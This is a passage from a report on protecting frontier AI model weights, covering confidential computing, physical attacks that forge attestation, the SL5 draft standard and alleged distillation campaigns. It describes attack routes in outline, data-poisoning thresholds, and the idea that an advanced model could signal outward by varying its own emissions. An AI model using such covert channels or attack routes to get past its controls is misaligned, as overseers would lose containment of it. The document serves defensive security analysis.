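1. The host processor creates a confidential virtual machine, a walled-off computer within the server, and encrypts its memory with a temporary key.
2. The GPU starts up and accepts only firmware (its built-in software) that NVIDIA has signed.
3. The virtual machine and the GPU agree on secret keys, which they use to encrypt the data that passes between them.
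4. The host processor and the GPU each produce a signed report on what they are and which software they are running. This process is known as attestation. The GPU's report relies on an identity key that NVIDIA burns into the chip during manufacture.
5. The developer's key service checks both reports against a list of approved hardware and software. If they match, it sends the virtual machine the key to the weights.
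6. The virtual machine decrypts the weights and sends them over the encrypted link to the GPU, which keeps them in its own memory.

The weights in GPU memory are not encrypted, because the GPU has to read them constantly and encryption would slow it down too much (Jain, Go and Mahajan, 2026, *CloakLM*). Access controls in the chip protect the weights instead, by refusing requests from outside the protected area.

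### What it protects against

When all of this works, an intruder who takes over the server's operating system can't read the weights. Neither can a cloud administrator who controls the hypervisor, the software that divides a server among customers. But the developer still has to trust the signed reports, because its key service has no other way to check what is at the other end of the connection.

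Attestation shows which software is running, but that software may still have flaws. If a developer had approved a system containing the XZ backdoor, its attestation reports would still have matched the key service's list of approved software. An intruder who takes over the program that answers customers is inside the protected area and can read whatever that program can, so egress limits and inference verification are still necessary. Anyone who can edit that list can also approve their own program.

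The manufacturers exclude some attackers too. NVIDIA's threat model, as Gu and colleagues describe it, covers an attacker who controls the host, taps the link between processor and GPU, replaces firmware or unplugs the GPU. It excludes sophisticated physical attacks, such as opening the chip's package to tap its memory. Intel and AMD also exclude attacks on the connection between the host processor and its ordinary memory modules.

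Customers could easily have expected more. Nertney and Mandakolathur write that the industry's confidential computing consortium wants to secure data "even from a 'super user' with direct access to the memory". In 2025 researchers showed that this protection depends heavily on the kind of access.

### Three physical attacks

That autumn, researchers at KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham published an attack called Battering RAM. A group at Georgia Tech and Purdue University published WireTap and then TEE.fail, which extended the work to newer servers. All three attacks need a small device between the host processor and its memory modules.

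| | Battering RAM | WireTap | TEE.fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published | 30 September 2025 | 30 September 2025 | 28 October 2025 |
| Affected products | Intel SGX on third-generation Xeon servers, AMD SEV-SNP | Intel SGX on third-generation Xeon servers | Intel SGX and TDX on newer Xeon servers, AMD SEV-SNP on Zen 5 |
| Equipment | Under €50 | Under $1,000 | Under $1,000 |
| What the researchers obtained | Access to read and change protected memory | The key that signs SGX reports | The key that signs SGX and TDX reports, and secret keys from an AMD virtual machine |

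SGX is an older Intel technology that protects a single program instead of a whole virtual machine. SEV-SNP is the current version of AMD's SEV. According to *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a forum analysis, the WireTap attack took less than 45 minutes.

Earlier work had put the cost of such equipment at around $170,000. In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) built theirs from second-hand parts, and they think a hobbyist could do the same. Their device would fit within the $1,000 budget that RAND allows an OC1 attacker, so its price would stop almost no attackers. The attacker must also be able to open the server and control its operating system, which is hard for most outsiders but normal for whoever operates the machine.

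None of the three attacks read a GPU's own memory. TEE.fail got around NVIDIA's protection through the Intel processor next to the GPU. Chuang and colleagues used a stolen Intel key to present another computer's GPU report as their own. They then ran AI software unprotected while passing NVIDIA's check.

### Why an update will not fix it

The attacks all work because server processors encrypt the same data at the same memory address in the same way each time, so an observer without the key can still recognise repeated patterns. Intel's earlier design for personal computers varied the encryption with every write. Chuang and colleagues explain that Intel gave this up on servers to raise protected memory from 512 megabytes to a terabyte. AI servers need the larger amount, so they cannot go back to the old design.

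Intel has indicated that it cannot change the encryption in existing processors through an update. A full fix therefore needs new hardware, and *TEE Anchor* (2026) describes waiting for that as unrealistic.

Intel and AMD do not plan a fix for these attacks. Intel replied to the first two that it had placed physical attacks out of scope in 2021 and would not register the problem as a vulnerability. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) repeats that position. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) also calls such attacks out of scope and announces no countermeasures. Both companies had documented the exclusion before the attacks, so they broke no written promise. But a customer who bought the technology to avoid trusting a data centre's operator must still trust the operator not to carry out these attacks.

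Some existing features offer partial protection. Intel says a mode on its two newest server generations gives extra protection against Battering RAM by checking memory for tampering. However, TEE.fail affects both generations, and it only needs to observe memory without altering it. AMD's Zen 5 processors can hide encrypted memory from the host's software, which was AMD's response to earlier attacks by malicious hypervisors, but a device attached to the memory connection can still see the encrypted data.

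### Why forged attestation is worse than a leak

A thief who reads one machine's memory gets only what that machine holds. Gu and colleagues worked with a server with eight 80-gigabyte GPUs. A two-terabyte model would need at least 25 such GPUs, or four servers, and a thief who wanted the whole model might need a device in every server. But a thief with a forged attestation report can request the key to the entire weight file from the key service.

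Chuang and colleagues could also use their stolen signing key to forge reports for any computer, even one far from the machine that held the key or one with no protected area. The attacker therefore needs physical access only once, much as Storm-0558 needed to steal Microsoft's signing key only once.

That one machine does not have to belong to the developer or its partners. If the key service is badly designed and accepts every genuine Intel processor with current updates, an attacker can buy a server, extract its key at home and use it to forge reports. The attacker would still need the encrypted weights and a way to reach the key service. A remote intruder inside the developer's network might have both, and could then steal the weights without physical access to the developer's hardware.

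WireTap demonstrated this on the test network of a blockchain that relied on SGX, using a forged report to join and obtain a secret meant only for trusted machines. Anyone could join that network with their own hardware, but an AI developer chooses its data centres, so it can have the key service accept only specific processors that it knows are in guarded buildings.

Even then, the length of the list matters, because small risks add up across machines and years. Suppose, for illustration, that each machine on it has a one-in-100,000 chance per year of someone secretly tampering with it. The chance that at least one is compromised within a year is then 1% for 1,000 machines and nearly 10% for 10,000. A developer could shorten the list by giving each data centre its own keys and sending its best model to fewer places. It could also withhold keys from any machine that someone has opened until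 its own staff have inspected it.

According to Chuang and colleagues, several blockchain projects have begun to check a processor's location or identity in this way. *TEE Anchor* proposes a more general scheme in which an organisation, as well as the manufacturer, vouches for particular machines. These measures need no new chips, but they restore some of the trust in the operator that confidential computing was supposed to make unnecessary, since somebody has to confirm where the machine is and who has physical access to it.

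### Attacks that need no physical access

Other attacks work entirely through software. Many use side channels, which leak information through a system's behaviour, such as its timing or the patterns in its encrypted memory. *Heracles* (Schlüter, Wech and Shinde, 2025) showed that a malicious hypervisor could obtain passwords and encryption keys from virtual machines protected by AMD's SEV-SNP. The blog Unmitigated Risk lists an attack, HyperTheft, that extracted model weights through a side channel in encrypted memory.

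Gu and colleagues found gaps in NVIDIA's system as well. It encrypts the contents of certain commands to the GPU but not the records that organise them. In their slides for *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, they conclude that the system protects bulk data "but not always the context around it". They reported their findings to NVIDIA and still call the technology a major step forward. Their work does not show that an outsider can read a model's weights.

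Software attacks are more useful to a remote intruder than attacks that require a device on a memory module. Manufacturers can also fix many software flaws with updates, and the developer's key service can refuse keys to any machine that lacks the latest ones. The developer should probably set that rule itself, because vulnerable Intel machines kept their trusted status for months after flaws came to light in 2022, according to Unmitigated Risk.

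### Who could use the physical attacks

KU Leuven says attackers could reach a server through maintenance staff or government surveillance, and warns that Battering RAM leaves no trace. Model weights are most exposed on machines in partners' buildings and in foreign countries. Authorities in a foreign country may be able to order the operator of a data centre there to let them in.

Attackers could also gain access through bribery, which RAND's experts rated likely to work for both criminal groups and states. A bribed technician could install a small device without understanding it and leave the building before anyone uses it.

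The 2025 attacks are relevant to the dispute over whether Claude is safe from the staff of the cloud companies that host it. They did not test Amazon's server design, but they support the critic's side, because a ban on logging in does not stop someone from attaching a device to a server.

Confidential computing can still reduce insider risk considerably, because it removes the easy, remote ways of reading memory. At the illustrative rate of one thief per thousand people a year, replacing 1,000 administrators who can read the weights with 50 technicians who can open the servers cuts the yearly risk from 63% to about 5%. Cameras and a rule that two people must be present are also more practical for 50 technicians in one building than for 1,000 administrators working remotely.

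### Chips that do not rely on the host

TEE.fail got past NVIDIA's check because NVIDIA's protection depends on the host processor. This is also true of Blackwell, NVIDIA's successor to Hopper. An accelerator (a GPU or another chip built for AI) that controlled its own memory and proved its own identity would block this attack route, since a forged Intel report would no longer be enough to obtain the key. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) calls for such accelerators and cites Ascend-CC, a 2024 research design that does not require trusting the host processor. Chip makers take years to develop new security features, so an AI developer that wants them around 2030 has to persuade its suppliers soon.

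An independent accelerator would still hold readable weights in its own memory. Gu and colleagues consider this memory difficult to tap because it sits inside the GPU's package and an attempt is likely to destroy the chip, but Jain and colleagues treat the readable weights as a real gap. Both can be right, since a broken chip would stop a hobbyist but probably not a state with a budget of up to $1 billion. NVIDIA's *Trusted Computing Solutions Release Notes* state that one Blackwell card, whose memory is more exposed because it is outside the chip, encrypts the traffic to that memory.

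### Sealing the weights in hardware

A secure weight module (SWM) would put a physical barrier around the readable weights. *AI Security Priorities*, the research agenda of July 2026, describes it as specialised, tamper-resistant hardware that safeguards weights against theft and misuse. The idea resembles the sealed device RAND proposed in 2024. The agenda's experts ranked the module eighth in importance among all their priorities. They listed it as something still to be designed and built, so there is no measured overhead.

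Companies already use tamper-resistant hardware to protect secret keys, and some of these devices erase their contents when someone opens them. Protecting a frontier model this way would be harder because it fills several servers, whereas a key fits on one small chip. The hardware would have to enclose all the servers and their cooling, or consist of many sealed units connected by encrypted links. Repairs would also be harder. Accidentally erasing the weights would matter less than losing a key, because the developer could reload them from an encrypted copy.

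### Scrambling the memory

CloakLM, from June 2026, works on existing hardware. It responds to attacks such as Hermes, in which researchers reconstructed a neural network exactly from the traffic between a server's host processor and its GPU. Jain and colleagues explain that AI software usually stores weights in large, continuous blocks and reads them in a predictable order. Someone who captures the raw data can therefore work out which numbers belong together.

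CloakLM limits the traffic that could carry weights out, shuffles the weights and scatters them across the GPU's physical memory. The legitimate software uses a map to read the model in its normal order. Jain and colleagues tested the system with LLaMA and Qwen models and report that it ran at close to normal speed. They put the delay from confidential computing at roughly 10 to 20%. If every answer occupied a machine that much longer, a service with 10,000 servers would need another 1,000 to 2,000 to handle the same number of requests.

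CloakLM rearranges the weights but does not encrypt them, and it describes its goal as "cost imposition, not secrecy". A state that captured all the pieces could take its time putting them back in order on its own computers. Brown and colleagues expected that an attacker could undo much of a similar rearrangement, although they were considering a different kind of theft.

CloakLM also does not defend against an attacker who controls the operating system, hypervisor or firmware of the machines running the model. Confidential computing is best at stopping those attackers, so the two work better together than either does alone. CloakLM would add some protection for the readable weights in GPU memory, and confidential computing would make CloakLM's map harder to steal.

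### What has changed since 2024

RAND's experts agreed in 2024 that confidential computing was the strategic next step. The technology was then new for GPUs. NVIDIA released its guide for general use in February 2024 and extended it to cover Blackwell in August 2025.

Some companies now use confidential computing for AI. NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions* names Apple, which is using NVIDIA's GPUs to expand the service that answers requests from its customers' devices, and Deepgram, which uses it to protect the weights of its voice models. Apple built its service mainly to keep users' data private, so its example is weaker evidence about protecting weights. NVIDIA also writes that Deepgram's weights stay encrypted throughout active use, but that can't be literally true inside a Hopper GPU, which needs readable weights to compute.

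Jain and colleagues write that most AI models still answer requests without confidential computing because of the delay it causes. They give no count, and they are proposing a faster addition to confidential computing. But the July 2026 agenda's experts ranked implementing confidential computing fourth in importance, which suggests they also think developers have much of this work left to do.

Frontier models are also the hardest to protect this way because they need many chips. On the server that Gu and colleagues used, a protected virtual machine could use only one GPU. Nertney and Mandakolathur describe modes for several GPUs on both Hopper and Blackwell, but every machine that handles readable weights has to support the protection. A developer that relies on confidential computing against states would therefore have to show that the protection covers the whole cluster and that the key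 service accepts only processors whose location it has checked.

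## The SL5 draft standard: what stopping a top-priority state operation would take

Knowing where every processor is does little good if the building, its staff or the goods going in and out are not secure. In March 2026 the SL5 Task Force, which Lisa Thiergart co-leads, published a first draft of security rules for a whole site. The rules are meant to stop OC5, RAND's strongest class of attacker, with about 1,000 people and up to $1 billion. The draft is version 0.1, and Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) kept that number when they updated it on 4 June.

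### Who wrote it and what it covers

The task force began in March 2025 as part of an American non-profit. *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, from the Institute for Security and Technology, describes about 50 participants. By the time of the draft, the technical group alone had about 100, including security engineers from frontier developers, government specialists and data centre operators. Thiergart and colleagues thank OpenAI's head of information security and Anthropic's deputy head, among others, but add that those thanked do not necessarily endorse the draft.

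The task force wants developers to be able to switch to SL5 by 2028 or 2029, within six months of deciding to, but is not asking them to adopt it now. The first draft therefore concentrates on things that take years to prepare, such as buildings, chips and staff vetting.

The draft standard is mainly intended for a developer close to fully automating AI research. Thiergart and colleagues expect that, at that stage, a model will be worth more for speeding up the developer's own research than for answering customers. The standard cuts the protected network off from customers, so its whole design depends on this expectation.

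The draft builds on SP 800-53, a catalogue of security measures from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Many organisations already use the catalogue, which leaves blanks for each to fill in. The draft fills in the blanks for about 40 measures. For example, one measure allows only people with suitable authorisation to enter unescorted, and the draft sets the required authorisation as its own highest staff grade. A complete version would add most of the rules that the US Defense Department applies to secret data in the cloud.

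RAND's *Achieving AI Model Weight Security Level 3 (SL3)* (2026) adapts the same catalogue to defend against criminals and insiders. It lists 262 measures, which RAND thinks a developer could introduce in six to 12 months. The buildings and chips required for SL5 alone take longer.

### Seven barriers

| Barrier | Main requirement | Route it closes |
|---|---|---|
| Air gap | The protected network has no connection to outside networks | Break-ins over the internet, and remote control of malware |
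| Weight enclaves | Every system that reads the weights sits in a separate inner network and runs only approved, signed code | Copying by a hijacked account or a researcher's own program |
| Data cap | Hardware limits how much data can leave an enclave | Bulk copying by someone who already controls the enclave |
| Shielded rooms | No windows, no wireless devices, double-door entrances | Eavesdropping, hidden transmitters, strangers who follow staff in |
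| Protected accelerators | The chips deny the server access to their memory, encrypt the links between them and resist tampering | A hijacked server, or a tap on a cable |
| Staff grades | Five levels of vetting, with two people present in protected rooms | Planted, bribed or coerced employees |
| Inspected suppliers | The developer tracks its suppliers, X-rays critical parts and tests a sample of chips | Counterfeit or doctored hardware |

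The enclaves handle training, fine-tuning, answering questions and research on the model's internals. Every program must be tested and signed before it runs there. Researchers can try out new code more quickly in the rest of the protected network, where they have no direct access to the weights. AI models also design and run their own experiments there, in confined environments.

This arrangement would make the data cap hard to keep. If 10,000 copies of a model worked as researchers, each writing 50 tokens a second at about four bytes per token, they would produce 173 gigabytes a day. At that rate, they would use up RAND's SL5 allowance of 50 gigabytes a month in about seven hours. Thiergart and colleagues leave the size of the cap open. They suggest removing the model's intermediate reasoning before its answers leave the enclave, or sending out only high-level plans for weaker models to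 carry out.

The rooms follow ICD 705, the US rules for places where intelligence staff handle their most sensitive information. Computers give off weak radio signals from which a nearby receiver may be able to recover data, so the draft also requires shielded racks for the machines that process the weights. The racks must weaken signals by 100 decibels, to one ten-billionth of their power. Thiergart and colleagues also want to stop an advanced model from sending messages by varying its own emissions.

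Radio leaks matter more for keys than for weights. In 2014 researchers at Ben-Gurion University in Israel used an isolated computer's video cable as a transmitter to send up to 60 bytes a second to a nearby phone. At that rate, two terabytes of weights would take about 1,000 years to send, but a 32-byte decryption key would take about half a second.

The data cap also does little to protect research ideas because, as Thiergart points out, an algorithmic secret can be just a few lines of code. RAND counts 44 ways to reach such secrets, compared with 38 for weights. Engineers know these secrets too, so to protect them the design depends on the air gap, vetting and limiting who knows what.

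### What carried malware across earlier air gaps

Isolation has failed before, even at closely guarded state sites. Stuxnet, a worm discovered in 2010, was built to damage centrifuges at Iran's Natanz uranium enrichment plant, where the control computers had no internet connection. The security company Symantec found that the worm could travel on USB drives and run as soon as someone opened the drive's folder on a Windows computer. It used four zero-days, and parts of it carried valid signatures made with keys stolen from two Taiwanese hardware makers.

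The attackers had first infected a few other organisations in Iran, apparently because people or files from those organisations would eventually reach the plant. Once inside the plant, Stuxnet could operate without further instructions. It changed the speed of the centrifuges while the operators saw normal readings.

The US military had a similar failure in 2008, when a worm reached its classified networks after someone plugged an infected USB drive into a laptop at a base in the Middle East. All 17 malware frameworks that ESET counted also used USB drives. Researchers have shown that sound, light and radio can carry data out of isolated computers, but a USB drive is faster and more reliable.

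These cases are only a partial guide to weight theft, because Stuxnet was well under a megabyte and only had to get in, whereas a thief has to get terabytes out. The cases are a more direct warning about sabotage, which the draft also aims to prevent. A small piece of malware that quietly spoiled a training run would not have to send any data out.

Under the draft, all outside data stays in a separate staging area until it passes a check. But large files move between enclaves on encrypted physical media, the kind of carrier attackers used to get past earlier air gaps. Encryption protects the file if someone steals the drive in transit, but not the receiving machine from a file that an attacker tampered with before it was encrypted. The receiving enclave therefore also has to check who signed the file and open it with software that is as simple as possible.

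Outgoing drives need at least as much care, because one drive can hold an entire model and the data cap does not apply to it. An attacker or corrupt employee who can choose or obtain the drive's encryption key could use the drive to bypass the cap.

### One enclave, one site

Each weight enclave has to fit in a single facility, and no network may connect two enclaves directly. Any transfer too large for the data cap therefore has to be carried on a physical drive. This is only a nuisance when a developer copies a finished model to a second site, but it could rule out training one model at several sites at once.

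In the simplest form of such training, each site works on different data, and the sites combine their changes to the weights after every step. For a model with a trillion weights, one exchange could be two terabytes. A courier who delivers that much in a day averages 185 megabits per second, about as fast as a good home connection. But if the sites waited a day after every step, a run of 100,000 steps would take 274 years.

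Sites could exchange their changes less often. Thiergart and colleagues speculate that daily exchanges by drive might work for reinforcement learning, a stage in which a model practises tasks and learns from the results. A 90-day run would have 90 exchanges. The sites' copies of the model would diverge between exchanges, and it is unclear how much this would harm a frontier model's training.

The alternative is to train at one very large site. Help Net Security's *AI sovereignty makes data centers strategic targets for cyber operations* (2026) puts the Indiana site that Anthropic and Amazon use at the equivalent of 471,000 high-end processors and about 751 megawatts of power. A developer with a site that size may not need a second one for a given training run.

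But if a model is kept at a single site, one attack could make it unavailable. In March 2026 Iran targeted two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates, and debris from a downed drone damaged a third in Bahrain, causing regional outages. A second enclave elsewhere would keep a model available after such an attack, but it would give thieves another copy to try to steal.

### Why the public cannot connect

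A model that serves the public cannot fully follow this design, because customers have to reach it from outside networks. Even if the developer made an exception for them, RAND's 50 gigabytes a month would allow ten pages of text a day for only about 55,000 people, while the popular service in Brown and colleagues' example has 100 million daily users. Attackers can also sign up as customers and write whatever they like, so every question is a possible means of attack.

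Thiergart asked in 2025 whether models could answer requests at all under SL5. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) gives a qualified yes, describing an SL5 facility that only runs finished models. The facility uses data diodes, which let data through in one direction only, and mathematical proofs that critical components behave as designed.

RAND now thinks such a facility can be built with proven technology, two years after it called SL5 as a whole impossible. But the new judgement is much narrower, because it covers a facility with limited connections, fixed software and few people with physical access. RAND therefore recommends the facility for national security, emergency response and pilot projects.

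In *Roadmap to Secure Data Centers*, Comer and Young (2026) chose similar restrictions for a data centre that has to withstand attacks by a state. Their system may be slow and available only some of the time. An intelligence analyst might accept that, but a company whose software calls a model thousands of times an hour would not.

Comer and Young also doubt that adding controls to general-purpose systems can achieve much. This challenges the task force, which started from a general catalogue of controls. The task force could reply that a research data centre can't have fixed software, because researchers change their programs every day. It does restrict the enclaves to the minimum software, but training and research will always need more software than a machine that only answers questions.

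A developer could keep its best model inside an SL5 facility and serve an older or smaller one from ordinary data centres. It would then give up the income from selling access to its best model, and the model it did sell would not have SL5 protection.

### What the authors could not settle

Thiergart and colleagues doubt that a private company can vet its staff well enough. Employees would fill in a form modelled on the one for US security clearances, and the developer would check it against sources it can legally use. People in the two highest grades and their referees would also be interviewed. Employees from the third grade up would have to report foreign contacts and would face limits on outside jobs. The developer would repeat the checks every 13 to 18 months.

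A company cannot check applicants against classified intelligence files, though, and an agent whom a state has prepared for years may pass every check that relies on public records. The duty to report depends on employees' honesty. Linwei Ding, who hid his second employer from Google, would presumably not have reported it. US state laws may also limit monitoring, and the task force has not decided how to screen foreign employees to an equivalent standard.

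The SL5 Task Force is working on two ways to vet people who enter the enclaves unescorted. One uses government investigators and may need new legal powers. The other is the company's five-grade scheme, which would work better if the government shared information.

The second open problem is poisoned data, training material an attacker has altered to plant a hidden fault in the model. The draft requires automatic screening and human review of suspicious items, but Thiergart and colleagues concede that no current method is good enough against sophisticated attackers. A larger training set offers little protection, because in research cited by Help Net Security, the number of poisoned samples an attack needed stayed nearly constant as the set grew. If an attack needs 250 documents and screening catches 99% of them, the attacker has to plant 25,000, which is not many for a state with access to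 the open internet.

The protected network outside the enclaves may include remote offices, for example in San Francisco, connected by encrypted lines. Each line needs two encryption devices in a row from different suppliers, so that a flaw in one product does not expose the traffic. The task force also does not know whether this is enough against the strongest states. Better devices are available only to the government and its contractors.

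Finally, the developer's own security chief would certify that the rooms meet the standard. Thiergart and colleagues ask whether this self-certification provides meaningful assurance. The security chief has a conflict of interest, because the developer loses money whenever a site fails.

### The case for a national effort

Sella Nevo, first author on RAND's 2024 study, argues in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* that the US government should lead the work over two to three years. He argues first that companies bear only part of the damage from a compromised model. If a foreign state plants a backdoor for use in a future war, the developer's profits don't suffer in peacetime. He also argues that a company that pays for strong security falls behind rivals that don't.

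The government also has things that companies can't buy. Nevo wants agencies to share secret intelligence on threats, help screen staff and release protective technology for chips. Every quarter, the National Security Agency, the military's Cyber Command and the CIA would test important AI systems by attacking them with real zero-days and physical break-ins, techniques that Nevo argues commercial testers cannot replicate.

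For the buildings, Nevo proposes three stages:

- A feasibility study would look at whether the government could convert existing sites, and at the legal powers it would need.
- Small pilot facilities would run finished models but not train new ones. They could also take in a model that turned out to be dangerous after training.
- Full-scale facilities would follow at a cost of tens of billions of dollars. The government would own them and run them with companies, as it does with its national laboratories.

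Others have proposed parts of this. *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, from the US policy institute IAPS, recommends that the Commerce Department map the supply chains of AI data centres and discourage the use of parts from China. Thiergart suggests offering cheaper power or exemptions from building rules to developers that reach a high level of security. This would leave the sites in private hands.

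### Cost, speed and control

Large AI data centres are expensive anyway, so a price of tens of billions of dollars is less prohibitive than it sounds. Help Net Security puts the cost of one planned in the United Arab Emirates at $30 billion. Nevo's figure covers entire facilities, so it is little help in estimating how much the security adds. Shielding, custom chips and duplicate staff would certainly add something, and an ordinary building is hard to shield once it is full of machines.

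Slower research may be a bigger drawback. Thiergart says the strict separation of information that is usual in secret government programmes would reduce productivity too much for an AI company, and that government clearances take too long. Engineers also don't want to move to remote data centres. The remote offices and the separate space for quick experiments are meant to address these complaints, but each gives an attacker another place to start.

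A simple calculation shows when the delay is worth it. Suppose a developer is 12 months ahead of a rival state, and a theft would wipe out the whole lead. SL5 slows the developer by three months over the next year but cuts the chance of theft to 10%. Its expected lead is then

(12-3) × 0.9 = 8.1 months

Without SL5, the expected lead is 12 × (1-q) months, where q is the chance of theft under ordinary security. SL5 gives a longer expected lead only if q is above about a third. The numbers are invented, and the calculation ignores the harm a state could do with a stolen model, which would justify SL5 at a lower q. But it shows why the task force and Nevo both want to prepare the measures now and switch them on when the danger justifies them.

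That plan requires the developer to recognise at least six months in advance that it will need SL5, and switching on SL5 cannot protect a model that a state has already copied. Intruders in the old network may also be able to tamper with software or data as it is moved to the new one.

The third objection is that a company that accepts help from the state also comes under its control. According to Just Security, a presidential memorandum in June 2026 directed the Pentagon, the Energy Department and the intelligence agencies to form security partnerships with willing AI companies, including help with vetting staff. A week later the government sent Anthropic a letter about export controls on some of its models. The Commerce Department lifted the controls on 30 June after two weeks of negotiation, but the threat of similar action against future models remains.

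Officials had also suggested barring foreign employees at US developers from frontier models, but dropped the idea from an executive order after the industry objected. Such a ban would remove people whom Thiergart considers irreplaceable. She wants a new kind of vetting that is open to anyone willing to work for the American side.

Government-owned facilities would go further. RAND's levels assume a foreign attacker, and none of the seven barriers would protect a developer from a government that owns the building. Whether that is acceptable depends on how much one trusts the government with the most capable models.

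### Signs of building in 2026

The most concrete sign is in a profile of Thiergart by MATS, a research training programme, which says her team is prototyping mock SL5 data centres in coordination with frontier developers. A mock-up can show whether researchers can work under the rules, which would help settle the argument about productivity before anyone pays for a full-scale site. It holds no valuable weights, though, and does not show that any developer will adopt the design.

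The US government has mostly produced analysis so far. In July NIST published the first public draft of its *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (2026), which looks for security gaps in AI data centres and makes basic recommendations. The legal briefing *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* (2026) links the draft to the Trump administration's plan for technical standards for high-security AI data centres. These recommendations fall well short of SL5, but a government standard could eventually give inspectors requirements to enforce.

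At the end of November, *Eight Ways the President Can Secure U.S. AI Companies* (Feldman, Xiao and Dagher, 2026) was still urging the US government to treat the security of frontier developers as a national responsibility rather than a private business decision. In August, RAND researchers had recommended starting detailed design and prototyping of their facility, even though they thought the technology was ready.

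A target of 2028 or 2029 therefore looks optimistic for anything beyond a pilot. The protected accelerators will probably take the longest, and the task force lists their availability as an open question. The Institute for Security and Technology thinks that, on the present course, developers will probably automate AI research before SL5 is in place. The standard would then not be protecting the models it was written for.

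## Copying a model without stealing its weights: the distillation campaigns

When a developer sells access to a model, rivals can use its answers to train their own models, even if they never reach the weights. This is called distillation. AI companies routinely distil their own models to make smaller and cheaper versions. On 8 September 2026, three US agencies accused six Chinese companies of distilling American models without permission.

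### What the agencies allege

NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) alleges that DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI have used millions of requests to take billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024. The agencies say the Chinese government has probably been aware of this, and they call distillation the core of these companies' development strategy.

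Anthropic does not sell Claude in China, and its terms and OpenAI's both restrict using their models' answers to train competing models. The agencies say the companies got around such rules by using resellers that hide who is asking and by sharing premium subscriptions among teams of developers.

The most detailed figures come from Anthropic, whose *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) covers the first three campaigns in the table. Tom's Hardware reports Anthropic's claim about Alibaba, and Инк gives the later figures for Moonshot and DeepSeek.

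| Company | When | Exchanges with Claude |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Reported in February 2026 | Over 150,000 |
| Moonshot | Reported in February 2026 | Over 3.4 million |
| MiniMax | Reported in February 2026 | Over 13 million |
| Alibaba | April to June 2026 | 28.8 million |
| Moonshot | May to July 2026 | Over 23 million |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July 2026 | Over 12.1 million |

The numbers have grown, though Anthropic may also have become better at spotting such traffic. According to NDTV Profit's *Moonshot Secretly Routed User Requests Through Claude, Anthropic Says*, some of the later requests came from Moonshot's own customers. Anthropic says Moonshot passed their questions to Claude, presented the answers as Kimi's and used them for training.

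### The replies, and what outsiders can check

China's Commerce Ministry called the accusations baseless and described distillation as a common, neutral technique. In a statement translated in National Law Review's *China’s Commerce Ministry Rejects U.S. Accusations of “Industrial-Scale” AI Distillation*, it accused the US of double standards because American companies distil Chinese models too. But Chinese developers publish many of their models for others to build on, while Anthropic forbids the use it complains about. The charge of double standards has more force on copyright, since American AI companies face lawsuits for training on other people's copyrighted work, as CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models* notes.

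Moonshot denied that distillation explained the gains in Kimi K3, its July 2026 model, and credited architectural changes instead, according to VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026). DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.AI did not immediately respond to the Associated Press about the advisory. When Nature published DeepSeek's paper on its R1 model in 2025, DeepSeek said that it had not trained R1 on reasoning examples generated by OpenAI's models, but that the base model's training data included web pages containing AI-written text.

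Some of the agencies' details do not fit the public record. They say DeepSeek collected data for R1 and V3 between late 2024 and mid-2025, and they list GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the sources. Those models came out in August and September 2025, months after R1. The agencies may have meant later versions of DeepSeek's models, but then their dates are wrong. Their list for Moonshot also includes GPT-oss-20b, which OpenAI published for anyone to download and build on. These discrepancies do not refute the main allegation, but they are reason not to rely on the lists without other evidence.

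The claim that Moonshot used Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3 could be true. The two models launched about five weeks apart, which is enough time to add Fable's answers to the last stages of training but not to build K3 around them. The Insider's *Белый дом обвинил китайских создателей самой мощной открытой ИИ-модели Kimi K3* reports that in an outside test, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research found that K3 identified itself as Claude in a significant share of answers. Training on Claude's answers would explain this, but so might Claude-written text in K3's web training data.

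The best independent evidence is a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents, published in The Straits Times as *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*. In one case, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University turned about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 into 10,750 training examples for an Alibaba model. The review confirms that the practice is widespread, but not the fake accounts or the volumes, which only the American companies and their partners can see in their logs.

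Reuters also found that, in official documents, the Chinese government encourages distillation in industry but does not tell companies to distil American models. US officials raised the issue with Chinese regulators in July 2026, so Beijing has known about the accusations since at least then. Public sources do not show whether it knew of particular campaigns earlier.

### What a student model learns

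A company that distils a model sends it many questions, discards the poor answers and trains its own "student" model on the rest. Training changes the student's weights so that the teacher's words become more likely. In symbols, it minimises

-Σ log q(y_t)

where q(y_t) is the probability the student gives to the t-th token of the teacher's answer. The teacher's weights do not appear in this sum. The student keeps its own architecture and weights, and learns to behave like the teacher on the kinds of question its makers asked.

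Anthropic says DeepSeek had Claude grade answers, which gives a student model a score to improve on in reinforcement learning. DeepSeek also asked Claude to write out the reasoning behind finished answers, because a model learns more from a worked solution than from a bare result.

DeepSeek's original R1 paper, from January 2025, measured the gap that remains between student models and their teacher, R1. DeepSeek trained smaller open models on about 800,000 examples prepared with R1.

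| Model | Maths (AIME 2024) | Science (GPQA Diamond) | Programming (LiveCodeBench) |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1, the teacher | 79.8% | 71.5% | 65.9% |
| Llama student, 70 billion weights | 70.0% | 65.2% | 57.5% |
| Qwen student, 32 billion weights | 72.6% | 62.1% | 57.2% |
| Qwen student, 7 billion weights | 55.5% | 49.1% | 37.6% |

The best student on each test scored about six to eight points below R1. DeepSeek also trained the 32-billion-weight model by reinforcement learning without a teacher, and that version scored only 47% in maths. At that size, copying a strong model worked much better than reinforcement learning alone.

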